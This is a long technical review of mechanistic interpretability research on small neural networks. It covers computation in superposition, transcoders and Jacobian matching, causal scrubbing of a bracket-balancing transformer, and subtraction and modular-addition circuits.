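These results describe very large networks. The proof for one layer uses a number of neurons proportional to log⁸ m, which for 100 inputs is about 200,000 before any constants, far more than the 4,950 that the obvious solution needs. Hänni and colleagues point out that they treat only on-off features, not continuous ones. In *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, Adler and Shavit prove that for a broad class of problems, computing m′ outputs in superposition takes at least on the order of √(m′ log m′) neurons.

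Training produced a different solution. Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, trained networks of 1,000 neurons on universal AND with 100 inputs, three of them active at a time. Every neuron received every input, multiplied by one of two weights, such as 0.1 and −0.25, and contributed to every output.

To see how this gives an AND, sort the neurons by their weights on two inputs, v₁ and v₂. Let A be the average output of neurons with 0.1 on both, C the average for −0.25 on both, and B₁ and B₂ the averages for the two mixed groups. The readout is 4(A + C − B₁ − B₂). With a bias of 0.05 and no other active inputs, it works as follows:

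| v₁ | v₂ | A | B₁ | B₂ | C | Readout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Other active inputs add noise, which the readout reduces by averaging over many neurons. The networks still used this design when one neuron was available for every pair. With ten or more active inputs, the design tended to fail, and in some cases the network computed roughly 0.4(v₁ + v₂) instead, which is not an AND.

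Newgas's network may differ from the theory partly because it is small. Hänni and colleagues' construction connects a neuron to each input with probability log² m/√d, where d is the number of neurons. For a network of Newgas's size, this probability is 0.67, so the construction would be dense too, with each neuron connected to about two-thirds of the inputs.

Newgas also objects that most of the computation in the 2022 experiments was trivial. The hidden layers were smaller than the input, so the networks were short of both neurons and dimensions, and the results cannot show the separate effect of each shortage.

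### The dispute over compressed computation

In 2025, Braun and colleagues introduced a test that looked cleaner. Their network had 50 neurons and 100 equally important features, and had to output x_i + ReLU(x_i) for each feature. A residual path carried x, so the neurons only had to compute the ReLUs. A network that computes 50 of the ReLUs exactly and leaves out the other 50 has an average squared error of 0.0833 per active feature. The trained network reached about 0.06 and treated all the features alike, so it seemed to compute 100 functions with 50 neurons.

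*Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* (Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues, 2025) traced the advantage to interference between features instead. The network stored its features along random directions in a stream with 1,000 dimensions. Two such directions typically have a dot product of magnitude about 0.03, so reading one feature back from the residual path also picks up a little of all the others. The neurons could lower the loss by cancelling some of this interference, without computing ReLUs any better. In effect, the training target was ReLU(x) + Mx, where the matrix M mixes the features.

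When Bhagat and colleagues removed M, the trained networks no longer achieved a loss below 0.0833. When they added small amounts of M, the advantage grew almost in proportion to the amount added. Braun and colleagues had suspected that the residual path only helped with training, so Bhagat and colleagues tested this by training a network with M and then continuing without it. The loss immediately rose to 0.0833 or above, which is strong evidence that the network had been using M, although they did not fully work out how.

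One explanation for the failure to share neurons is the squared-error loss. A single error of 1 adds as much to this loss as a hundred errors of 0.1, so training does little to favor many small errors over a few large ones. With fourth powers, the single error would still add 1, but the hundred small errors would add only 0.01 in total. A commenter on the 2025 work had suggested a loss that penalizes outliers more heavily.

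Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) tried this in *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*. Heimersheim also co-wrote the sceptical paper. They kept the 100 features and 50 neurons, removed the residual path, and made each feature active 2% of the time. The network trained on squared error still learned half the features and ignored the rest, but the one trained on the fourth power of the error learned all 100 about equally well. So did networks trained with every other exponent above 2 that they tried, from 2.5 to 8.

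| Network | Fourth-power loss, relative to the trained network |
|---|---|
| Trained network | 1 |
| Description of it with three fitted numbers | 1.13 |
| 50 exact ReLUs, a constant for the rest | about 26 |
| 50 exact ReLUs, nothing for the rest | about 28 |

When the network cannot exploit M, a 26-fold advantage is hard to explain unless the features share neurons, and the weights show how they do. Each feature connects to a "codeword" of five to seven neurons with weights of about 0.34, and to all other neurons with weights of about −0.02. Each neuron belongs to 10 to 12 codewords. A positive input activates the neurons in its feature's codeword, and the output weights, which nearly invert the input weights, turn this pattern back into the right feature.

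Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim checked this by moving one feature's activations onto another feature's codeword. The largest output was then always the second feature's. They also built networks from scratch with designed codewords and only three adjustable numbers: the weight inside a codeword, the weight outside it, and the scale of the output. The best of these had 1.12 times the trained network's loss. The role of the remaining variation in the trained weights is partly unexplained.

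This reduces accuracy. Codewords overlap, so an active feature leaks into the outputs of inactive ones, and the network limits the resulting error by shrinking all its outputs. For positive inputs, they rise with a slope of about 0.81 instead of 1. If a later layer computed |x| as 2ReLU(x) − x using such an output for ReLU(x), it would get 0.62 at x = 1 but about 1 at x = −1. A larger weight on the ReLU term would correct this imbalance but would not remove the leakage.

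In *Neural networks learn bloom filters* (2026), Gibson describes another network he trained with similar codewords. Its task is closer to a sharp test, because it has to output a fixed value for every active input, however large the input is. The network behaves like a Bloom filter, a data structure that marks several positions for each stored item and treats an item as present if all its positions are marked, so it occasionally reports an item that isn't there. Gibson has not yet fully explained how the network works.

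The sceptics were probably right about the original model, but changing the loss probably does produce what that model was supposed to show. Both trained examples are single-layer networks with sparse, independent inputs. For a version with 1,000 features and 500 neurons, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim checked only that the error was spread evenly and did not check for the codewords.

### Reading the absolute value back

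A probe can find functions that a network never uses. Hänni and colleagues prove that a linear readout can recover every AND even from a layer with random weights, if the layer is wide enough. Unlike probes, transcoders are trained to reproduce the computation itself.

Olah tested a transcoder on a layer that computes y = |x| exactly, so the right units are ReLU(x_i) and ReLU(−x_i) for every i. The transcoder was trained to predict y from x, with a penalty that kept few of its units active. By default, it recovered the right units almost perfectly. The common L1 penalty, which adds up the activations, led to duplicate units when there was spare capacity. Olah therefore used a version that comes closer to counting active units.

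He then made one input, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), appear in 5% of the training samples. The transcoder learned a special unit of the form ReLU(λp·x − b) that writes p to the output. For instance, with λ = 1 and b = 2, the unit is active only if the first three inputs add up to more than 2, and at p it produces the correct output by itself. The ordinary units for those three inputs changed so that they were off at p. An invented example for the first input is ReLU(x₁ − 0.6x₂ − 0.6x₃).

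| First three inputs | Correct first output | Ordinary unit | Special unit | Transcoder's first output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 1 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |

(The changed unit also switches on when x₂ is negative, but the unit for ReLU(−x₂) can cancel this by writing −0.6 to the first output.)

The special unit forms only if the point p recurs in the transcoder's training data and training penalizes active units. The point has to recur because a unit that serves one rare input is not worth having. The penalty matters because the ordinary units already predict the output at p perfectly, but three of them must be active to do so, while the special unit can do it alone. Olah varied the share of repeated samples and the strength of the penalty, and found that their product determined whether the unit formed.

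The transcoder's output at p is exactly right, so the prediction error there doesn't reveal that the transcoder computes it for the wrong reason. The first output is 1 in the original layer because x₁ is 1, but in the transcoder it is 1 because three inputs are large together. If you change x₂ from 1 to 0, the original output stays at 1, while the transcoder in the table predicts 0.4. The special unit would be a correct finding if the original layer had memorised p, but that layer has nothing specific to p.

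### Matching Jacobians

This difference shows up in the Jacobian, the table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. At p, the original layer's Jacobian for the first three inputs has 1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere. The example transcoder's Jacobian has a 1 in all nine places. The squared differences between the two Jacobians add up to 6, even though the outputs are identical.

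Olah's remedy, Jacobian matching, adds this sum of squared differences to the transcoder's loss. A full Jacobian for a stream with 512 entries has 262,144 numbers, so he multiplies both Jacobians by a random vector and compares the results, which takes little compute and gives the same penalty on average. In the experiment with the repeated point, the penalty removed the special unit, but the ordinary units for the three inputs remained slightly distorted.

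Olah presents the note as preliminary and asks readers to place low confidence in all its claims. He describes a loophole in which a transcoder adjusts its Jacobian using units that have large weights and very negative biases but are barely active. He also doubts that a transcoder should match a real model's Jacobian perfectly. If a feature is spread over ten neurons that also serve other features, the Jacobian contains small effects from this sharing that a good explanation should leave out. The codeword network has small effects of this kind, and Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim plan to use it to test interpretability methods.

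Jacobian matching also cannot distinguish between equivalent circuits. For example, ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) and 2ReLU(x) − x both compute |x|, so their Jacobians match wherever they exist and the penalty is the same for both.

### Transcoders that skip a step

A cross-layer transcoder covers several MLP layers. Each of its units reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. This avoids repeating the same feature at every layer, but it allows a unit to bypass a step that the model performs.

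*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) demonstrates this on a hand-built network with two MLP layers. Its four inputs are each −1 or 1, and it computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), which is true if a differs from b and c differs from d. The first layer has four neurons:

e = ReLU(a − b − 1),  f = ReLU(b − a − 1),  g = ReLU(c − d − 1),  h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

The sum e + f is 1 if a and b differ and 0 otherwise, and g + h does the same for c and d. One neuron in the second layer computes the AND of these two sums as ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1).

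Under enough pressure to keep few units active, the cross-layer transcoder reproduced both layers' outputs perfectly without using any second-layer units. Eight first-layer units acted as a lookup table, and four of them detected the four inputs for which the answer is true and wrote the final answer directly. Separate transcoders, one for each layer, did keep the second step of the computation. That step is real, because the network cannot produce the answer without the neuron that performs it.

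The training objective encourages the shortcut. Once a unit is active, letting it write to later layers adds little or nothing to the penalty, while activating another unit at a later layer increases it. Some versions also penalise the size of a unit's output weights, but they usually penalise the length of the single vector formed by all these weights, so writing equally strongly to four layers only doubles the penalty for writing to one. The paper reports preliminary signs of the same bias in language models, where nobody knows the true circuit.

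In an online discussion of the work, one commenter asked for inputs, such as values other than −1 and 1, on which the transcoder and the network give clearly different outputs. The commenter thought an unfaithful circuit matters only if it leads to wrong predictions on new inputs. One of the researchers replied that two different circuits can agree even on new inputs, so faithfulness requires more than good predictions.

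A hand-built shortcut supports the reply. The shortcut is the sum of four units ReLU(±(a − b) ± (c − d) − 3), one for each choice of signs. It equals the two-step network's output for all inputs between −1 and 1, not only at the 16 corners. Outside that range the two can differ. For a = 1.5, b = −1.5 and c = d = 1, the two-step network outputs 1 and the shortcut outputs 0. Within the range, comparing outputs or slopes cannot show that the shortcut skips a step, but an intervention can. Blocking e, f, g and h from reaching the second layer removes the two-step network's answer, which would not change if the network were computing the shortcut.

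Another commenter asked whether it matters that the transcoder uses one step, given that one layer is enough for this function. It matters if the goal is to learn how this network computes the answer, rather than only to predict it. The example is also unusually favourable to lookup tables because it has only 16 possible inputs, and the researchers acknowledge that such shortcuts may not be feasible in larger problems.

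Their preferred remedy, which they had not tested, is to penalise a unit's output weights separately for each layer, so that writing to four layers carries four times the penalty of writing to one. A third commenter had tried something similar on cross-layer transcoders for the language model Qwen 3 and saw little change in how the active units were distributed across layers.

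## Networks trained to check or count brackets

So far, "balanced" has meant only that a string has as many opening as closing brackets. The usual definition also requires each opening bracket to have a matching closing bracket later in the string, so "())(" is unbalanced although it has two of each. Redwood Research trained a small transformer to apply this definition to strings of up to 40 brackets, then tried to explain how it does so.

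The network has three layers with two attention heads each. It has no causal mask, so every position can attend to the whole string. The answer comes from a special token at position 0, just before the first bracket. Most of the 100,000 training strings were random and of even length, but some were tricky cases that other networks had misclassified. On the random strings, about 26% of which are balanced, the network is 99.99% accurate. It performs poorly on the tricky ones, so Redwood Research tried to explain its behaviour only on random strings.

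### The claimed algorithm

Let p_i be the share of opening brackets in the part of the string from position i to the end. A string is balanced exactly when p₁ is 0.5 (the count test) and no p_i is above 0.5 (the suffix test).

| String | p₁ | p₂ | p₃ | p₄ | Count test | Suffix test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (()) | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0 | 0 | pass | pass |
|)( | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.5 | 1 | pass | fail |
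|)) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | fail | pass |
| (()( | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.5 | 1 | fail | fail |

Redwood Research describes four steps. Head 0.0, the first head in the first layer, computes p_i at every position and writes it along one direction. The first two MLP layers turn these shares into yes-or-no results, one for the count test at position 1 and one for the suffix test at each position. Heads 1.0 and 2.0 copy the result of the count test to position 0. Head 2.1 checks whether the suffix test passed at every position and also writes the result to position 0.

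The weights support the first step well. At an opening bracket, head 0.0 attends roughly evenly to the current and later positions, regardless of which brackets are elsewhere in the sequence. Each bracket contributes a vector that depends on its type and hardly at all on its position. The average vectors for the two types point in almost exactly opposite directions (cosine similarity −0.995). If they are also equally long, the head writes p·v − (1 − p)·v = (2p − 1)v, which is zero at p = 0.5. The model therefore seems to have learned the plus-and-minus encoding that keeps a threshold at one half in place when LayerNorm rescales the stream.

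### What the scrubbing scores support

Redwood Research tested the account with causal scrubbing. As before, a score of 100% means the loss matches the original network's, and 0% means it matches the loss with shuffled labels.

| Hypothesis | Loss | Score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads 1.0 and 2.0 carry the count test, head 2.1 the suffix test | 0.52 | 88% | 88% |
| The count test also requires an opening bracket at the start | 0.30 | 93% | 91% |
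| The count test also gets its input from head 0.0 at position 1 | 0.55 | 88% | 87% |
| Only p matters in that input | 0.53 | 88% | 87% |
| The suffix test happens separately at each position | 0.97 | 77% | 85% |
| The same, with an adjusted share | 0.68 | 84% | 88% |
| Both detailed accounts combined | 1.22 | 72% | 82% |

The improvement from 88% to 93% came from strings such as ")(()", which have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but start with a closing one. Head 2.0 treats these strings as unbalanced. The simpler hypothesis allowed activations from these strings to replace those from balanced strings, and ruling this out cut the loss on balanced strings from 1.31 to 0.65. The researchers noted that they could not have told from the 88% alone that anything was missing, because the two versions of the test are strongly correlated in the data.

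The next two hypotheses concern the path from the share to the count test. Specifying that heads 1.0 and 2.0 depend on head 0.0 at position 1, and on whether the first bracket is open, brought the score back to 88%. Replacing head 0.0's output on these paths with its output on a random string gave 84%. The head therefore matters here, but treating it as irrelevant lowers the score by only four percentage points.

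The researchers then split the output of head 0.0 into the part that p predicts and a remainder. Swapping the remainders freely between strings left the score at 88%, which is good evidence that the count test uses little of the remainder.

For the suffix test, the researchers drew the input to head 2.1 separately at each position, from strings that gave the same result there. This test is harsh because a sign of failure in any one of up to 40 draws is enough to make the head mark the string as unbalanced. The score fell to 77%, and the loss on balanced strings was 3.61.

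Part of the trouble was that head 0.0 also pays some attention to earlier positions. If it pays them a total of b, the share it computes is

p_adj = b·p_before + (1 − b)·p_after

where p_before and p_after are the shares of opening brackets before the current position and from it onwards. In the string ")))))(", the last bracket alone has a share of 1. With an invented b of 0.7, the adjusted share is 0.3, so the suffix test passes there and only the count test catches the error. The two versions of the suffix test agree on every string that passes the count test, so the algorithm as a whole still gives the right answers. Using the adjusted share raised the score to 84%.

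Another refinement also raised the score from the original 77% to 84%, although a more specific hypothesis should be harder to satisfy. In this version, the researchers drew the outputs of the first attention layer and the first two MLP layers from separate strings. They concluded that the score rose only because mixing the pieces diluted the signs of failure in any one string. To guard against this, they propose an adversary who can require pieces to come from the same string whenever the hypothesis allows it.

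The combined account scored 72%, with a loss close to the sum of the losses of its two halves. A predictor that ignores the string and always gives a 26% chance of "balanced" scores higher, at 87%, with a loss of about 0.57. One of the researchers acknowledged this in a comment, but argued that the network is so confident that each scrubbing error adds a lot to the loss, and that recalibrating its outputs would probably reverse the result. The accuracies support this argument, since the combined account reaches 82% and always answering "unbalanced" reaches 74%. The division of labour between the three heads is therefore well supported, but the detailed account of how they get their inputs captures only part of what the network does.

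### Does the classifier test for equality?

Redwood Research did not test which neurons carry out the count test. Its hypotheses treat the MLP layers as a black box that takes p and returns yes or no, and it left claims about individual neurons to future work. Causal scrubbing could not easily answer that question, because it does not readily distinguish a tent function from an absolute value.

The network could be perfectly accurate without any component that tests whether p₁ equals 0.5. If p₁ is above 0.5, the string fails the suffix test at position 1, as "(()(" does in the table. The count test only has to catch strings with too few opening brackets, so a ramp that checks whether p₁ is at least 0.5 is enough.

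The network's 99.99% accuracy shows that the lower side is sharp. If each bracket is equally likely to be open or closed, about 1% of 40-bracket strings have 19 opening brackets, start with an opening bracket and pass the suffix test. Only the count test can reject these strings, and there are similar near misses among shorter strings. A network that failed on many of them could not be that accurate.

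The suffix test needs a steeper curve than the count test because it also covers suffixes with an odd number of brackets. For example, "())(" followed by a balanced string of 36 brackets has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. The only suffix with too many opening brackets starts at position 4, where 19 of 37 brackets are open, a share of 0.5135. The ramp therefore has to climb within a gap of 0.0135, compared with 0.025 for a near miss of the count test. If head 0.0 puts 3% of its attention on the first three brackets, the gap shrinks to 0.008. Such strings are rare in random data, so they barely affect accuracy. They may be one reason the network has trouble with tricky strings, but testing this would require sorting its errors by the size of the gap.

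A notebook from ARENA, a training course in AI safety engineering, examines individual neurons in a bracket classifier of this kind. It plots each neuron's contribution at position 1, along the direction that later signals an unbalanced string, against p, the share of opening brackets. Some neurons respond mainly when p is above one half and others mainly when it is below. Together they could form the two arms of an absolute value. In the second MLP layer, some neurons also respond differently when p is near 0.5 than when it is higher or lower.

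A ReLU neuron in the second MLP layer can do this, but one in the first layer that reads only p cannot. The plots therefore look more like the two-layer tent, in which one layer computes a distance and the next cuts it off, than like three neurons in a single layer. They also suggest that the network responds to an excess of opening brackets, even though the suffix test makes this unnecessary.

These plots show how the neurons behave on real strings, where other features vary along with p. For example, a string with a very low share of opening brackets is more likely to start with a closing one. Showing that a neuron responds to p itself would require a sweep over p, and showing that the network relies on that neuron would require an ablation.

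### A threshold made by attention

Parts of a transformer other than its MLP neurons can make a sharp decision about brackets. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, November 2025) describes language models that OpenAI trained on Python code while forcing most of their weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is not zero, so each neuron has few connections to trace. For each of 20 simple tasks, a pruning algorithm removed as many parts as it could, replacing their activations with averages, while keeping the loss on the task at a fixed level. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of ordinary models with the same loss on the training data.

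In the bracket task, the model has to close a Python list with one square bracket if the list is flat, or with two if it is a list inside a list. Gao and colleagues traced the circuit by hand:

1. The embedding of an opening square bracket writes to three entries of the residual stream.
2. A head in layer 2 combines these entries into a bracket detector, averages it evenly over all the tokens so far, and writes the result to a single entry. This is the share of opening brackets, just as in the construction with uniform attention.
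3. A head in layer 4 uses this share as its query, the vector it compares with other positions to decide where to attend. It turns on only when the share is high enough.
4. The output of this head raises the logit for two closing brackets.

The threshold in the third step comes from an attention sink, an extra learned term in the softmax that absorbs the head's attention when no token scores highly. Suppose there is one token to attend to, its score is w·s for a share s, and the sink has a score of c. The token then receives the weight

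e^(ws) / (e^(ws) + e^c) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(ws − c)))

This is an S-shaped curve in s with its midpoint at c/w. It can replace a ramp without using any MLP neurons, but a sharper curve needs a larger w. The weight rises from 1% to 99% as ws increases by 9.2. In a text of 20 tokens, one opening bracket gives a share of 0.05 and two give 0.1, so w would have to be about 184 for the weight to rise that much between them. A ReLU ramp over the same gap has a slope of only 20, even though it reaches 0 and 1 exactly.

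The pruned circuit includes 48 neurons in the last MLP layer, and removing them harms its performance. But the circuit works without them if the output of the layer-4 head is scaled up, so on this task they mainly amplify a result that attention has already computed. On ordinary training data, replacing this MLP contribution with a linear function raised the loss by about a fifth as much as removing it did. These neurons use GELU, so the example would be weak evidence about ReLU constructions even if they did set the threshold.

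The strongest evidence for the circuit is that Gao and colleagues could use it to predict the model's mistakes. Because the average covers all earlier tokens, an unmatched bracket in a comment before the list should make a flat list look nested. When they added such a comment, the model closed the flat list with two brackets instead of one. The average should also shrink as a list gets longer, until a nested list looks flat. The unpruned model made this error too, and its probability of the correct answer fell along with the value in the entry that holds the share.

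A steeper threshold would not prevent these errors. One opening bracket among 10 tokens gives a share of 0.1, while two among 40 give 0.05, so no fixed threshold on the share can classify both lists correctly. The balance test avoids this problem because equal numbers of opening and closing brackets give a share of 0.5 at every length.

Gao and colleagues describe themselves as "reasonably confident" in this account. They made two simplifications by hand, removing the last MLP layer and a part of layer 3 that largely repeated layer 2. They warn that rescaling one part to replace another can hide superposition. Their circuits also do not pass full causal scrubbing, partly because the size of an activation often matters, not only whether it is high or low. The entry for nesting depth, for example, takes three typical values, one each for text outside a list, in a flat list and in a nested list.

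It is also unclear how far the finding extends to ordinary models. Forcing weights to zero favors circuits with very few connections, such as a head that averages everything or a head with a sink. A model without this constraint may spread the same threshold over many more parts.

### Counting activation patterns

McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, reports such spreading in a small transformer with ReLU neurons, trained on brackets. The paper also covers Pythia-70m, a language model with about 70 million parameters, but its analysis of MLP neurons is limited to the bracket network, which has 104,448 parameters. This network has two layers, each with four attention heads and 256 neurons. It reads strings with three kinds of brackets and gives three answers at every position: the kind of the current bracket, the number of opening brackets still unmatched (up to a maximum of 8), and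 whether the string has broken a rule so far.

In McCann's account, one head in the first layer averages +1 for each opening bracket and −1 for each closing bracket over the positions so far, which gives the depth divided by the number of positions. The first MLP layer then classifies this value as one of nine depths. A head in the second layer averages the evidence that a rule has been broken, and the second MLP layer tests whether this average is above zero.

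The neurons have no biases, but the network receives 1/(t + 1) as an input at position t, counting from zero. If d is the depth, a neuron that subtracts k/(t + 1) from the average d/(t + 1) computes ReLU(d − k)/(t + 1), which has its kink at d = k however long the string is. RMSNorm, this network's simpler version of LayerNorm, multiplies both terms by the same factor, which leaves the kinks in place. McCann does not show that individual neurons have these weights, so this is only one way the layer could work. Chiang and Cholak's hand-built network for PARITY uses the same method, and its output also shrinks as the string grows.

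McCann recorded which MLP neurons were active for each of 220,738 samples to see how the layers divide up their inputs. Each distinct combination of active neurons in a layer is an activation pattern, within which the layer computes a linear function. The first MLP layer showed 67,313 patterns and the second 145,834. Based on these counts and the substantial weights of all 256 neurons in each layer, McCann concluded that the layers implement "a distributed quantisation" instead of using a small set of neurons with one job each.

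The number of patterns is weaker evidence for this than it appears. If all 256 neurons responded only to depth, each would switch at one depth, and the layer could show at most 257 patterns. The much larger count shows that the neurons also respond to other things, such as position and the kind of bracket, but not how many of them help to sort the depth. 17 neurons that switch independently can produce 131,072 patterns, nearly twice the number in the first layer. The count also depends on the number of samples. The second layer showed about two-thirds as many patterns as samples, so a larger sample would probably have revealed many more.

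The argument from the weights has a similar gap, because neurons with large weights may not be useful. In McCann's results, two attention heads in the second layer have output weights about as large as those of important heads, yet removing either changes the loss by less than 0.0001. Removing neurons one at a time, or in groups chosen by the positions of their kinks, would be a better test of how widely the computation is spread across neurons.

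Even predicting all nine depths correctly does not prove that the MLP layer separates them. Logits that are linear in the depth d can single out a middle value when there are nine possible answers, though not when there are only two. Suppose depth k has the logit β(kd − k²/2). For d = 3 and β = 1, the logits for depths 2, 3 and 4 are 4, 4.5 and 4, so depth 3 has the highest logit, and the correct depth is likewise highest for every other d. Confident predictions are harder to produce. If the network has only d/(t + 1), the correct answer leads by β/(2(t + 1)), so β has to be very large for long strings. A ReLU layer can increase this lead, but correct answers alone are not enough to determine whether it uses tents, ramps or something less regular.

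The depth answer is also the least exact of the three, with an average loss of 0.00036, compared with 0.00004 for the kind of bracket and 0.00012 for the broken-rule flag. McCann attributes this to soft boundaries, where the network divides its probability between neighbouring depths. The effect is small, since a loss of 0.00036 corresponds to a typical probability of about 0.9996 for the right depth, but ramps of limited steepness would be expected to cause this kind of error.

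McCann also trained four more networks with the first network's input and output weights held fixed. They behaved almost identically to the first, but the effect of removing a component from the first network only moderately predicted the effect of removing its counterpart from another (correlations of 0.52 to 0.69). The weights still differed most in the second MLP layer after the best alignment McCann could find. A neuron-by-neuron account of one bracket network, including one based on ARENA's plots, may therefore not apply to another network that gives the same answers.

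### An experiment on the missing step

The equality test in Redwood Research's classifier has only been inferred from the input and output of its MLP layers. An experimenter could test it directly by starting from a balanced string, varying the amount of v that head 0.0 writes at position 1, and recording what the first two MLP layers send to heads 1.0 and 2.0. If the layers compute a tent function, their output would level off on both sides of p = 0.5, while an absolute value would keep changing as p moved away. If the network uses only the threshold that the task requires, the output would change below 0.5 and stay flat above it.

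The sweep needs to extend to shares of opening brackets that random strings rarely reach, because a learned curve could look like an absolute value near one half and level off only at those shares. Resampling the neurons that respond above one half would then show whether the network uses them. This test would be most informative on strings with too many opening brackets, with head 2.1's output fixed at its value for a balanced string so that the network could not get the answer from the suffix test.

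## Networks trained to compare and combine numbers

The bracket networks compare a share with one fixed value, one half. Comparing two numbers is harder because the threshold depends on the second number. Researchers have studied the internals of small networks that learned to subtract, to do modular addition, and to judge whether two items are the same.

### The sign of a difference

*2 digit subtraction* belongs to a series of blog posts about a one-layer transformer with four attention heads and 512 ReLU neurons. The network reads a problem such as "46 − 16 =" and outputs the sign of the difference, then its size, here + and 30. Each number from 0 to 99 is a single token with its own learned vector, so nothing in the input shows that 46 lies between 45 and 47, and any continuous feature for a number's size has to be learned in training.

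Training did create it. At the "=" sign, the pre-activations of many neurons are close to c₁(a − b) + c₂. One attention head attends only to a and another only to b, and their contributions to these neurons have opposite slopes. (The researcher later fixed a bug in the calculation of the heads' contributions, so this part is less certain than the fits to the pre-activations, which don't depend on it.)

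For neuron 17, c₁ is −0.024 and c₂ is 0.126, which puts the kink at a − b = 0.126/0.024 = 5.25. The neuron is off when a exceeds b by 6 or more and on otherwise. Most of the important neurons of this kind raise the logit for minus and lower the logit for plus.

The network answers plus by default. With the embeddings of both numbers set to zero, the plus logit is 18.6 and the minus logit is 6.2. The network then answers plus for every pair and is right on 50.5% of them, the share with a ≥ b (ties such as 50 − 50 count as +0).

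Because of this default, a kink at a = b would be inconvenient. The minus logit starts 12.4 below the plus logit and has to be ahead as soon as b exceeds a by one. If every sign neuron switched on at a = b, the gap between the two logits would have to change by more than 12.4 in a single step. If they all switch on at a − b = 5.25, the gap can close over 5.75 steps and reach zero halfway between a = b and b = a + 1, which takes a slope of only about 2.2. However, confidence is then low near ties. At a = b, plus would lead by only 1.1, giving it a probability of about 75%. This example only illustrates the trade-off, since the other neurons may have different kinks. The researcher's summary of the algorithm simplifies by placing the kink at a = b.

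The network gets the sign right on 98.5% of the 10,000 pairs, so it fails on about 150. These errors may well cluster among the 199 pairs where b = a or b = a + 1. Sorting the errors by a − b would show whether they do.

The researcher tested the account by removing neurons and by substituting the fitted formula:

| Change to the network | Loss on the sign | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.068 | 98.5% |
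| Zero the 270 neurons with \|c₁\| above 0.001 | 3.79 | 12.7% |
| Zero the other 242 neurons | 0.069 | 98.5% |
| Replace every pre-activation with its linear fit | 0.080 | 97.9% |

The score in the second row differs from the 50.5% that always answering plus would give, so zeroing the 270 neurons does more than remove the evidence for minus. These neurons may also support plus, the default answer, or zeroing them may push the network into a state that real inputs never produce. The threshold for including neurons was also low, and many of them have other functions. The last row is better evidence, because substituting the formula causes errors on only about 60 more pairs.

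A linear score would be enough to get the sign right, but attention and the embeddings contribute almost nothing directly to the logits, so the answer has to pass through the MLP neurons. These neurons act as hinges that mostly activate in the same direction, with no second set to cancel their growth and form a ramp that levels off. The minus logit keeps growing with b − a, while the plus logit stays at its default however large a − b becomes.

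### The size of a difference

The subtraction network computes |a − b| by using attention to order the two numbers, instead of using the textbook pair of opposed neurons. It outputs the sign first, and the sign token then becomes part of its input. At that token's position, head 3 attends to the larger number (a after a plus, b after a minus) and head 0 attends to the smaller one. The neurons therefore always receive the larger number in one role and the smaller number in the other, so they only have to subtract in one direction.

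To check this, the researcher forced heads 0 and 3 to attend entirely to the predicted number and switched off the other two heads. The loss fell slightly, from 0.0181 to 0.0168. So the comparison of a and b happens once, in the hinge neurons, and reaches the next step as a written symbol. If this is right, feeding the network a wrong sign should make head 3 select the smaller number, which would be easy to test.

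The output now has to single out one of 100 answers, and the network does this largely with waves. Many neurons respond to each number with an oscillation on top of a linear trend, at 0.33, 0.39 or 0.48 cycles per unit, so the waves repeat every two to three numbers. Suppose the correct difference is d and each candidate answer c gets the score

cos(2π·0.33(d − c)) + cos(2π·0.39(d − c)) + cos(2π·0.48(d − c))

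The right answer scores 3, and the answers one above and one below it score −2.2. The highest-scoring wrong answers are 46 and 54 away from it and score 2.2. Near misses are therefore among the easiest answers to rule out, although they are the hardest cases for a tent function. The remaining confusions are between distant numbers, which a broad linear trend can separate. The sharpness comes from the learned vectors for the number tokens, which can alternate from one number to the next without any steep function in the MLP layer.

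A wave in a and a wave in b do not yet make a wave in a − b. For that the network needs products, because

cos(ωa)cos(ωb) = ½[cos(ω(a − b)) + cos(ω(a + b))]

A ReLU applied to a sum of two waves produces terms of this kind, among others. The readout can then combine many neurons so that the a − b parts add up and the a + b parts cancel. Substituting formulas at successive stages gave mixed results:

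| What a fitted formula replaces | Loss | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.0181 | 99.94% |
| All pre-activations | 0.0222 | 99.92% |
| All activations after the ReLU | 2.496 | 19.79% |
| The same, with the product terms made larger | 0.091 | 98.79% |

In *2 digit subtraction*, the formula for the inputs to the ReLU is very good, but the formula for its outputs failed until the researcher enlarged the product terms, which the paper itself calls perverse. A fit should already give these terms the size that best matches the activations. If a larger size works better, the formula is probably missing other terms that push the logits in the same direction. The 98.79% score is also weaker support than it would have been on a first attempt, because the researcher enlarged the terms only after the formula had failed.

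The researcher was about 85% confident in the overall algorithm but was not fully satisfied with this step, and ran out of time to test whether the a + b parts cancel. Studies of modular addition, where a network has to keep the a + b parts, have examined the same question in much more depth.

### The pizza algorithm

Modular addition wraps round at a fixed number p, as on a clock face, where 10 + 3 = 1. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues reverse-engineered a one-layer transformer for this task. They found that it places each number a on a circle, at the point (cos ωa, sin ωa), where ω = 2πk/p and k is a whole number. The network adds numbers by adding their angles, and the logit for each candidate answer c is proportional to cos(ω(a + b − c)), which is largest when c is correct. Networks typically use several circles with different values of k.

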